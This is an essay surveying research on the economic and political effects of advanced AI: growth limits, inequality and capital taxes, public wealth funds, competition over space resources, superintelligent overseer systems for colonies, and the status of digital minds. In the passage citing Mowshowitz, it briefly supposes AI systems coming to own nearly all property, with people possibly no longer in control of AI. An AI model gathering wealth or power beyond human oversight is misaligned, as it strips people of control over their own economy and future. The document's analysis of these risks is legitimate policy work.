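Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most developed reason, which is that production depends on its weakest links. The paper describes the economy as a set of essential tasks, so even unlimited amounts of some tasks can't make up for a shortage of others.

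Suppose there are ten tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily more of one can replace another, is one half. Output is then 1 divided by the sum of 1/Yᵢ, where Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done. If workers do one unit of each task, output is 1/10. If machines then do an unlimited amount of one task, output rises only to 1/9. If they do an unlimited amount of nine, output rises to 1, ten times the original output, and stays there until machines can do the last task too.

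Jones and Tonetti fit a more detailed model to American data and simulate two scenarios. If automation continues as it has in private business generally, growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060, once machines have taken over the final tasks. The paper is preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

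Weak links could delay an intelligence explosion as well as an industrial one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a model in which growth in AI research slows if people have to keep doing some essential part of it.

How long the delay lasts depends on when the last weak links are automated. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario in a recent talk had growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner. Both rates are far above any that a leading economy has sustained.

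Economists as a group expect much less growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and robots do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% a year if that scenario happened, compared with 2.5% when they did not assume any scenario. If a country with 25% of world output grew 3.5% a year while everyone else grew 2.5%, its share would rise to about 30% in 25 years, so these forecasts do not imply that one country would come to produce most of the world's output.

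But the economists were very unsure, and their 80% range for growth in that scenario ran from 1% to 7%. The survey ended in February 2026, before Claude took over a substantial part of Anthropic's research. It is hard to see how growth could stay at 3.5% if robots did nearly all industrial work and AI could run companies, unless the remaining weak links held back output severely. The forecasts seem more useful as a warning that technology takes time to spread through an economy than as an estimate of what full automation would do.

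### When most income comes from ownership

The division of income within countries could change even without explosive growth. In rich countries, workers have historically received about 60 to 80% of national income as wages. The rest has gone to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and other productive assets.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Inequality from saving alone therefore tended to correct itself. If robots can use the hammers, this correction disappears and inequality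 will grow as Piketty described.

Wages can rise even as labour's share of output falls. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while wages grow from 60 to 90, workers are 50% better off but their share falls from 60% to 9%. Their relative position changes, and comes to depend on how much capital they already own, what returns they earn on it and how much of those returns they save.

People start from very unequal positions. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public company shares held by American households, and the poorest half own 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many others have most of their wealth in a house, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy.

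Small differences in returns can lead to large differences in wealth. Suppose two owners start with $1 million each and reinvest everything they earn. The table compares their wealth when one earns 5% a year and the other 7%, and when rapid growth raises those returns to 50% and 70%.

| Years | Richer owner's lead at 5% and 7% | Richer owner's lead at 50% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
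| 20 | 1.5 times | 12 times |
| 50 | 2.6 times | about 520 times |

Saving matters as much as returns. If the second owner earns 7% but spends two sevenths of it, their fortune grows by 5% and never pulls ahead of the first owner's.

People without capital can acquire it by saving from their wages. Suppose a worker starts with nothing and saves $20,000 a year at a 5% return. After twenty years the worker has about $660,000, roughly a quarter as much as an owner who started with $1 million and reinvested everything at the same rate. If the wages disappear before the worker has saved anything, the worker still has nothing after twenty years, however high returns are.

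Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect that the rich will keep earning higher returns. New companies often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Entrepreneurs without inherited money can still get rich by founding such companies, but they would lose this opportunity if AI did the founding. Better financial technology might help small investors pool their money and get the same returns, but Trammell and Patel doubt it would close the gap entirely.

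Poor countries have been able to catch up because modern equipment made their many workers far more productive. If robots can do the same work anywhere, cheap labour no longer attracts investment, and a country's relative income depends mainly on the capital it started with. Natural resources would help a few countries, but they account for only about 5% of world income. A poor country might therefore gain from manufacturing like Germany's only if it already had factories or could persuade someone to build them.

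### What the critics dispute

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot, but doubts that it would approach 100%. Unless machines replace people perfectly in every task, labour's share falls to zero only if capital keeps accumulating forever. Investors will keep adding capital only while the return covers both the machines' loss of value and the reward investors want for waiting. AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete. If it loses 30% of its value each year and investors want another 3%, new machines must return at least 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80%.

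Even so, if labour's share fell to 20 or 30%, ownership would count for much more than it does now, though wages would still let some people build up capital. Albrecht's argument therefore works better against the claim that nearly everything will belong to today's richest families than against the claim that early ownership will matter more.

Labour could also keep a large share if people continue to want things that only people can provide, such as live concerts. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, 2026) gives an example in which a consumer's satisfaction is 10(1 − exp(−K)) + (1 − exp(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total, but people eventually get enough of them. If L stays fixed at 1, human-made goods receive about 9% of spending when K is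 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen. People may never get enough of some things that machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Other spending is competitive, as when two armies or two legal teams each try to outspend the other. People also have limited time, and an evening spent at a concert can't be spent on the astonishing entertainment that AI might produce. If a few famous performers earned most of the wages, a high share for labour would do little to help anyone else.

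A more basic objection is that the owners might not keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz argues that Trammell and Patel implicitly assume that people remain in control of AI and that courts keep enforcing property rights, even over galaxies. He thinks that AI systems with the right to own property would end up with nearly all of it because they would invest better. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thinks that people's understanding of property would change considerably in a world of such abundance.

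Property lasts only while someone with power enforces it, so whoever controls the government, or the AI systems that enforce its laws, could redistribute everything. This is a good reason to doubt long forecasts about particular fortunes. But large owners would be well placed to influence who holds power.

Mowshowitz also questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a life without ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. If output grew tenfold, a 5% tax would raise half as much as the world's output today, enough to end poverty many times over. Making everyone comfortable would be far easier than giving everyone comparable influence over the future. He accepts that unequal influence is a real problem, since people with enough money can often turn it into political power.

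### Taxes on capital

Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital that rises with wealth, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and perhaps a payment to every child. They admit that the tax would slow growth, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people save. They think it would still be justified, since almost nothing else would keep inequality from becoming extreme.

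Capital could leave a country that taxed it, and could leave faster when returns were high. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a return of 5%, it would take more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At a return of 100%, it would take about seven months. Robot factories would not need a trained local workforce, so small countries could compete for them by lowering taxes.

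Albrecht adds that investors can avoid the tax without leaving. If they insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half, they will invest only in projects that return at least 10%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. This objection is strong while most people still depend on wages, but much weaker afterwards. Other economists would rather tax consumption, which doesn't penalise saving, or land, which can't move. But a tax on natural resources can't raise more than the resources earn, which would be only about 5% of income at first.

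The next legislature can repeal any of these taxes, and wealthy people would have a strong incentive to lobby for repeal. A foreign government could also undermine them by offering a lower rate. An international agreement on minimum rates would help, but any member could leave. Today other countries can put pressure on a tax haven because its economy is small. If accelerating growth let a low-tax country attract most of the world's capital, it might become too powerful for other countries to pressure.

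### Public wealth funds

A government could instead own capital on its citizens' behalf. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The reasoning, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, is that as labour earns less, most wealth will go to the people who own the machines, so more people need to own them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. These suggestions to governments don't oblige OpenAI to pay anything.

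A fund has the advantage that its income rises with capital's share of national income, without a legislature having to vote for the increase. If the fund owns a tenth of all capital, it receives 3% of national income when capital's share is 30%, and 8% when the share is 80%.

But the fund can't spend all of this. Suppose it pays out everything it earns while private owners reinvest everything. With returns of 5%, its stake falls from 10% of all capital to 6.4% in ten years. With returns of 50%, it falls to 0.2%. To keep its stake, the fund has to reinvest as large a share of its income as private owners do, so its payments would be small at first. It also has to be able to buy into private companies, where the highest returns may be.

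Politicians could spend the fund on other things, stop contributing to it or change who receives the payments. How easily they can do so depends on the legal details. Alaska, for example, has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal without voters' approval, but it doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto.

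A government could make a fund harder to dismantle by giving citizens shares in their own names. Citizens would notice if someone took their shares away, and could probably sue. But they could also sell their shares and leave their children with nothing, which would be very hard to recover from once people could no longer earn wages. Trammell and Patel therefore mention the possibility of limiting how quickly people may spend such wealth.

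### Windfall promises and sharing between countries

Companies can also make windfall commitments, agreeing in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, for example more than 1% of world output. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a standard contract for this, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. Signing such a contract early costs a company little, because it will probably never earn that much.

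A company's promise to share a windfall becomes more expensive to keep as the windfall grows. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. In its October 2025 restructuring, the company replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about 26% of them. That stake may turn out to be worth more or less than the original promise, but the change shows that directors and investors can renegotiate a windfall commitment well before the windfall arrives. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change because they supervise charities. A contract with outsiders who had the right to sue would be harder to change, provided that courts could still enforce a judgment against such a powerful company.

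People in countries without a leading AI company have the least protection. They can't vote for the governments that would tax the profits, and their own governments could lose influence if they fell far behind. Foreign aid is one way to share the gains, but donors can change their minds. In 2015 Britain wrote into law a target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. It cut aid spending to 0.5% in 2021, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3% by 2027.

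Owning shares in AI companies might give other countries a more lasting part of the gains than aid would. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by Bostrom that the countries leading in AI merge their efforts into one or a few large, publicly traded companies that governments regulate like utilities. People and governments elsewhere could then buy shares before the profits arrived. But the host government could still tax away foreigners' profits or seize their shares, and concentrating AI in so few companies has the dangers of a single project.

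A country can also tax the AI-run factories on its own territory, as Germany could in Davidson's example. No foreign parliament can repeal that tax, although the owners may build their next factory somewhere else. A country that already has ports, power stations and a good supply chain would have some leverage over these owners. Many of the poorest countries have little of this, so they might need shares in the companies.

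### Bargaining while workers are still needed

Governments and employers today need workers, who pay much of the tax, serve in the army and can halt a company by striking. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour would reduce the incentive to care about people, while making those already in power more effective and harder to remove. Some economists argue that democracy spread because industrialisation brought together large numbers of workers who could organise. If that is why ordinary people have political power, they might lose it if AI takes their jobs.

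Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without this. The ability to cause serious damage can also give people power, and it may remain widespread after their labour has lost its value. A reply to their essay points out that a government running on machines would have little to fear from a biological weapon, for example, because such weapons mostly kill people. If threats of this kind did work, the government would have a reason to watch its citizens more closely. The reply seems right, so ordinary people's ability to cause damage is a poor basis for a lasting settlement.

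However, there are also reasons to wait. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. High taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. The country would also be rich enough to make everyone comfortable at little cost to the owners. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country can gain more from a smaller share if cooperation makes the total vastly larger. Leaders who understood this might fight less over the division.

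The best time to ask for a share may come before the gains are large enough to divide. People who don't yet know whether they will win or lose may also accept a deal more readily, as they do with insurance. But they may not want to pay for such a deal yet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 37% of economists and 48% of the public supported a universal basic income, and 46% of the economists opposed a tax on computing power. Almost 72% of the economists favoured a programme to retrain workers, but they gave it only a 10% chance of becoming law. Retraining would also help least in the case Trammell and Patel worry about, where few jobs are left to train for.

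What workers ask for matters, as well as when they ask for it. Union members who won higher pay in 2027 would lose the benefit if their jobs disappeared in 2030. If they won voting shares in the company instead, they would have an income that didn't depend on their work and some influence over the company's later decisions. They would still need courts to enforce shareholders' rights, as would every other owner, including the richest.

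## Who gets the resources of space

Shares in today's companies would matter less if most future wealth came from places that nobody yet owns. Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. People now use about 20 trillion watts, roughly 1/9,000 of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so energy use could grow at ordinary rates for a couple of centuries before people needed sources beyond Earth.

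An industrial explosion would leave much less time. If energy use doubled every year, an economy that ran on nuclear power would, after six years, release enough waste heat to warm the planet nearly as much as human pollution does now. After 13 years, it would use about as much energy as reaches Earth in sunlight. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, expect industry in space to outgrow industry on Earth eventually, partly because of this heat and partly because a solar panel in certain orbits collects 5 to 7 times as much usable energy as the same panel on the ground.

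Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson imagines that the United States comes to produce 90% of world output. Once it had invented everything there was to invent, other countries would copy its technology and catch up. But if the United States had already claimed 90% of the Solar System's resources, the others would have too little left to catch up.

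### From cheap launches to other stars

Expansion would start with cheaper launches. SpaceX already lands and reuses the lower stages of its rockets, and it intends to reuse all of Starship, the much larger rocket it is developing. This step seems likely because it needs only better versions of existing machines.

Machines in space would then have to build more machines from what they found there. They could mine asteroids, turn the material into solar collectors, and use the power to mine more. Enough of these collectors around the Sun would form a Dyson swarm. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the Sun's output would supply about two million times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth.

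Estimates of how long this would take are little better than guesses. *Eternity in Six Hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how machines could take Mercury apart in about 31 years, mining 99% of the material in the last four. An online essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, estimates that building a full swarm from asteroids would take 20 to 60 years, though its author calls the range a subjective opinion. One reader replied that if the machinery doubled every month, a million-tonne colony could grow to roughly the mass of Mercury in four years, provided it could get rid of the heat. Another compared today's space mining research to a medieval blacksmith's workshop next to a modern battery factory. The gap is large, since space agencies have so far brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material.

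The last step would be to send probes to other stars, each carrying an AGI system and enough equipment to build an industry on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have more than enough energy for this. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At half the speed of light, γ is about 1.155, so a one-tonne probe has 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules, or what people now use in about eight days. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. Here is how long it would take to emit enough for a whole fleet, ignoring losses at launch:

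| One-tonne probes sent to | Speed | Time for the Sun to emit the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion stars in the Milky Way | 50% of light speed | 2 hours |
| 200 billion stars in the Milky Way | 99% of light speed | 3.3 days |
| 4 billion other galaxies | 99% of light speed | 1.6 hours |

A swarm of solar collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light could supply the energy for the first fleet in about 12 weeks. Humanity would take about 4.5 billion years to use that much energy at today's rate.

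The argument is stronger on energy than on engineering. A one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light also has to slow down when it arrives. If its engine's exhaust moved at a tenth of the speed of light, all but about 4 kg of the probe would have to be fuel. Nobody knows how to build a self-replicating factory that weighs 4 kg, or how to protect it from dust at half the speed of light.

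### Why the first division might last

A short head start could decide who gets most of the Solar System's resources. The online essay on competition estimates that a Dyson swarm's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in its first four years. If the first builder invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would therefore have to invest $40 billion to catch up.

Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the Solar System. That depends on how long its head start is compared with the time industry takes to double. If two countries begin with equal industries, one of them six months earlier, and both keep doubling until they have used all the available material, the first country's share depends on how many times its industry doubles in those six months.

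| Time for industry to double | Share taken by the country that starts six months earlier |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% |
| 6 months | 67% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 98% |

On Earth, a follower can catch up with the leader after the leader stops improving. In this example, the gap between them becomes permanent at that point because no resources are left to claim.

But as one of the essay's readers objected, a country that could build self-copying industry would have strong reasons not to wait six months while its rival did so. It might also copy its rival's designs or start with far more machinery. The table shows how much a country would lose by delaying, which is a reason to expect any delay to be short.

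The latecomer could also try to take resources by force, so MacAskill's argument that the first division of star systems could last depends on star systems being easier to defend than to capture. An invader has to carry everything across light-years of empty space and then slow down, while the defender has the energy of a whole star. The defender would also get ten years' warning of invaders coming from 10 light-years away at half the speed of light, because the light from their departure would arrive first. MacAskill accepts in his Forethought essay that owners might sell or give away some star systems, but he expects the final distribution to depend heavily on the first one.

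At 99% of light speed, the warning shrinks to 37 days. An attacker who only wants to destroy things doesn't have to slow down, and a one-tonne object at that speed carries as much energy as 130,000 one-megaton bombs. So threats might work even if conquest were nearly impossible. A colony that took instructions by radio could also receive hostile software. MacAskill points out that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way round them, though he thinks advanced technology might make the defenders' advantage last.

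Defence may be weakest within the Solar System. McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, in *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, mention a perception among military planners that attackers have the advantage in space today. Satellites follow predictable paths and have little protection. The first valuable claims would also be in the Solar System, where rivals are hours apart at light speed instead of years. Arguments about defending distant stars therefore can't show that those first claims would last.

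The speed of light protects early arrivals in another way, since nobody can overtake a probe that is travelling almost that fast. A slower probe can be overtaken. One that leaves now at half the speed of light reaches a star 100 light-years away in 200 years. A rival could spend 90 years developing a probe that travels at 99% of light speed and still arrive nine years earlier. But if the first probe travels at 99% of light speed, even a beam of light sent at the same time would arrive only about a year before it.

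The same limit makes it harder for founders to control their settlements. A message to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years, so settlers there could abandon their founders' values long before anyone at home found out. The first division of space might therefore determine whose descendants or machines owned the galaxy, but not how they used it.

### Launches and orbital data centres in 2026

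SpaceX already has a large head start in reaching orbit. It made about half of the world's orbital launches in 2025 and carried most of the mass. According to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity once Starship is flying. However, rivals don't need equal capacity to reach space.

The space industry is still small, at about 0.6% of the world economy by an estimate in Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), but AI may change this. Google, SpaceX and Blue Origin all have plans for data centres in orbit, which would run on almost uninterrupted sunlight and need no connection to an electricity grid. Forethought lists these plans among the attractions of SpaceX's $75 billion share sale in June 2026.

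Data centres in orbit have no air or water to carry heat away, so they would have to radiate it. One that used a gigawatt would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency, but only about 1.2 square kilometres of radiators, if these were at room temperature and gave off heat from both sides. This fits the view of Parrack and Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, that cooling is easier than most people assume. They think data centres in orbit are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030, but that if Starship makes launches cheap enough, solar power in orbit could eventually cost less than any source on Earth. Whoever controlled the rockets would then have some control over the supply of computing power for AI.

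### Could the leader keep everyone else out?

Stone and colleagues examine two ways a leader might exploit such a position. In one, which they call soft lock-out, the leader would fill the best orbits with data centres and occupy the best sites on the Moon, leaving worse ones for its rivals. They estimate that building a comparable presence in space would cost a rival about $1 trillion, and that soft lock-out would add $49–73 billion. A country prepared to spend $1 trillion would probably not give up because of another 5–7%.

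Hard lock-out would mean shooting down rivals' rockets with interceptors stationed in orbit. Setting up a system to attempt this would cost about $150–390 billion, and running it for 20 years would bring the total to $0.6–1.6 trillion. The United States could afford that. Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, would have similar capabilities and is estimated to cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The US government has also become more open about fighting in space. In September 2026, it announced that it has weapons in orbit (Salter 2026, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*).

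Building a system of orbital interceptors that works may be hard. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces proposals for them back to 1961, and describes Golden Dome as more or less a revival of Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era programme. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the American Physical Society, describes such systems as fragile and open to countermeasures. Its main example is the intercontinental missile, whose engines typically burn for only about 170 seconds. A rocket carrying a satellite is an easier target, because it takes eight or nine minutes to reach orbit and usually leaves from a known site.

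However, Stone and colleagues based their cost estimates on today's fixed launch sites, and China already launches some rockets from ships. Rivals could also launch many rockets at once, destroy the interceptors, or threaten war on Earth. The leader would have to keep replacing its losses for as long as the blockade lasted. Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that the ability to do this, more than a surprise attack, will decide who has the advantage in orbit.

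Stone and colleagues give about a 10% chance that power in space will simply reflect power on Earth. They give about an 85% chance that growth in space will produce a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, with lock-out adding only a little to that lead. They give about a 5% chance that hard lock-out will produce a decisive strategic advantage.

These are judgements, but they are a useful check on the claim that whoever expands first gets everything. Even researchers who worry about this outcome, and have worked out what it would require, think it is unlikely by this route. They acknowledge that there may be other routes, and a 5% chance of permanent domination is still serious. Much also depends on what "recoverable" means. If industry doubled every month, a rival with plenty of resources might have only a few months to use them.

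### A race, an auction or an agreement

If nobody agrees on another rule, the resources of space will be first come, first served. MacAskill argues that this would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began. It would also encourage them to hurry. Regulators can limit hoarding with a use-it-or-lose-it rule. For instance, *Space governance problem profile* describes an American rule under which a company that doesn't launch half of its planned satellites by a deadline may lose the right to launch the rest. But that rule still rewards whoever can build fastest.

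An auction would instead favour the richest bidders, who MacAskill warns might lock in their economic power by buying star systems. The result for everyone else would depend on who received the money. If the organisers divided it equally, poor people might gain a great deal at first, but they would have sold a permanent asset, perhaps before anyone knew its value. Auctioning leases would let people reconsider the allocation when the leases ended. That could work for an asteroid, but it would be much harder to evict a tenant from another star system.

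Governments could also agree on shares in advance. Dividing the galaxy's 200 billion stars equally among about 8 billion people would give each person 25. Dividing them equally between countries would instead give each citizen of Tuvalu about 145,000 times as many as each citizen of India, and shares based on economic output would preserve today's inequality. MacAskill cautions that even a principled procedure could be a bad one. Whoever wrote the formula would have enormous influence, even if they weren't seeking power.

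The allocation of geostationary orbit is a small precedent for dividing the resources of space. Communications satellites often use this orbit because they stay above the same point on the equator. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reserves positions there for every member country in some frequency bands, which can protect countries that arrive late. It assigns other positions largely in order of application, which can reward applicants who don't intend to use what they request. In 1988 Tonga, which had no satellites, applied for 16 positions. After other countries objected, it received six and began renting them out.

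Bargaining also has dangers. In *Space Pirates, or, Subsidizing Industrial Sabotage in Outer Space*, Davies, Francois and Polanco (2024) model governments that subsidise technology for raiding one another's space companies because a credible threat gets them better terms in an agreement to outlaw raids.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space by use, occupation, claim of sovereignty or any other means. More than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit but, as War on the Rocks notes, not anti-satellite weapons.

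Lawyers disagree about whether a company can own what it digs up in space. Those who think it can compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but people own the fish they catch. The comparison is weaker for ice in a lunar crater because, unlike fish, the ice won't replenish itself, and a company that removed all of it would take most of the crater's value. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens rights to the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Harvard Independent's *Ec-10 Meets Asteroid Mining* reports the complaint that the American law bypassed the UN committee on outer space. A 1979 treaty, the Moon Agreement, would put such resources under international management, but none of the main space powers has ratified it.

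The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven partners launched in 2020, support the American view. They state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and they provide for "safety zones" in which other countries should avoid interfering with an operation. At least 60 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not, and the accords are not legally binding.

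Countries might gain control without owning anything. Orbital Estimate's *The Moon Without Ownership* predicts that rivals on the Moon will compete through safety zones, technical standards and communications networks. The Hoover Institution argues that the first country with a lasting presence there could set the rules and claim the best sites. China plans to land astronauts on the Moon before 2030 and establish a research station there with Russia before 2035. But Bleddyn Bowen, a space policy scholar cited by the Aerospace Corporation (2024), sees little economic or military advantage in projects between Earth and the Moon.

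The law has a larger gap for Dyson swarms, because a swarm's owner could collect sunlight without claiming any territory. The online essay on competition argues that using a swarm to seize power is currently legal, and points out that NASA's Parker Solar Probe already collects energy in orbit around the Sun without legal trouble.

The treaty has no means of enforcement, and a country can leave it by giving one year's notice. If industry doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in that year. Agreeing on stronger rules will be difficult because the UN committee works by consensus and views differ. Rainer Zitelmann, in Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon* (2026), argues that settlement needs private property rights, while Dowson, in *Who owns the skies?*, wants governments to treat space as a place for all humankind. Diplomats have discussed holding a fourth UN conference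 on space, UNISPACE IV, in 2027, which would be the first since 1999. It could only recommend rules, which governments would then have to adopt.

### Delaying or supervising the first interstellar probes

Governments could agree not to send probes to other stars until they had decided how to divide and govern them. Waiting 1,000 years would put only about one in 5.5 million of the galaxies now reachable out of reach. A signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light-years away, and the expansion of the universe shortens that distance by about one light-year for each year of delay.

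Waiting is difficult because everyone has to do it, and a single successful launch could start a settlement that copied itself from star to star. An industry using a thousandth of the Sun's output would need less than a ten-thousandth of a second to supply the energy to accelerate a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light. That energy use would be easy to hide, so inspectors would have to look for the launching equipment. They could do this while all industry was still in the Solar System, but they couldn't recall a probe that had left.

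Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor propose supervision as well as delay in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026). They worry about what they call galactic anarchy, in which every colony governs itself and nobody can stop the worst ones. A colony might waste stars in a race for territory, create suffering on an enormous scale, or, if physics allows, trigger a process that destroys everything around it at the speed of light. Punishment would come too late, since neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a crime for millions of years.

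Every probe would therefore carry a superintelligent AI system, the nightwatchman, which would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would monitor heavy industry and new AI systems, prevent a short list of catastrophic acts, and stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of itself. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts between people in distant star systems. Without that enforcement, someone on Earth who traded favours with someone in Andromeda might keep their side of the bargain for two million years before learning that the other had cheated.

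Delaney and Taylor concede that this would be a lock-in event. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, while dangerous groups would find a way round rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. A flaw shared by all the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony at once, but using many different designs would make it more likely that one failed. Delaney and Taylor want people to settle the final rules only after careful reflection, and perhaps to delay expansion until technology is nearly mature and the dangers are better known.

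Delaney and Taylor suggest that legitimate authorities could send later changes to every nightwatchman, but distance limits how much this could help. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so collecting votes from the whole galaxy and announcing the result could take 200,000 years. By then, some colonies would have lived under a mistaken rule for many thousands of years. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable star had been settled and, ideally, the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That would restore self-government, but it would also leave nothing to prevent extreme suffering inside a colony. Delaney and Taylor would probably oppose the proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules they were given.

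## How first decisions about digital minds could set their status

The first probes to other stars would probably carry AI systems and no people, so most inhabitants of distant colonies may be digital minds. How much their treatment matters depends partly on whether they can suffer, and nobody knows how to tell. The same question will come up much sooner on Earth, where companies already run enormous numbers of AI systems.

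A society could treat an AI system as property, which its owner may copy, alter or delete at will. It could treat the system as a being whose welfare counts, and limit what the owner may do, as many countries do for farm animals. Or it could give the system rights, such as the right to hold money, sign contracts or vote. AI systems have no rights under American law today, and lawyers haven't settled whether to class them as products, services or something else.

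### Deciding without knowing

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, philosophers and forecasters about digital minds, defined as systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Of the respondents, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, so the question of their status could become urgent during an intelligence explosion or soon after. The median respondent expected that if the first digital mind is an AI system created by 2040, digital minds will have a combined capacity for welfare equal to that of a billion people within five years of its creation.

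Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who take digital minds seriously. But they also cite a larger survey with a similar date, in which the median respondent among both AI researchers and the American public put the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050 at 50%.

Today's systems are weaker candidates for moral status. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), they could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

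Even proof that no AI system feels anything might not end the dispute over AI systems' status. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI system without feelings could still count as a person under John Rawls's political theory, which defines persons by their capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the resulting problem in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If people deny full rights to AI systems that deserve them, they may be keeping slaves, and deleting a system may be killing someone. If they grant full rights to systems that don't deserve them, they may sacrifice real human interests for systems that have no interests. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system that costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to save money seems callous if there is a serious chance that it is a person,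 even if it probably isn't. But keeping a billion such systems running would cost $120 billion a year, money that could pay for a lot of medicine.

### How a default hardens

If AI systems are property when companies begin using them widely, firms will sign contracts that assume they can pause or delete any system. Banks will accept the systems as collateral for loans, and customers will get used to the prices. Suppose scientists then find good evidence that the systems suffer, and a rule to prevent this would add $50 a year to the cost of running each one. The rule would cost owners $50 million a year for a million systems, or $50 billion for a billion. Its share of the industry's costs would be the same in both cases, but with a billion systems many more people would have a reason to oppose it. Countries that did not adopt the rule could also undercut those that did.

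*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this with factory farming. The wild ancestors of hens laid 10 to 15 eggs a year, and breeders have raised that to as many as 300. Owners of AI systems would have the same motive to select for productivity, and could do it far more quickly. Farmers now slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year for meat. Some people who condemn these farms still buy from them, and several experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected something similar with digital minds.

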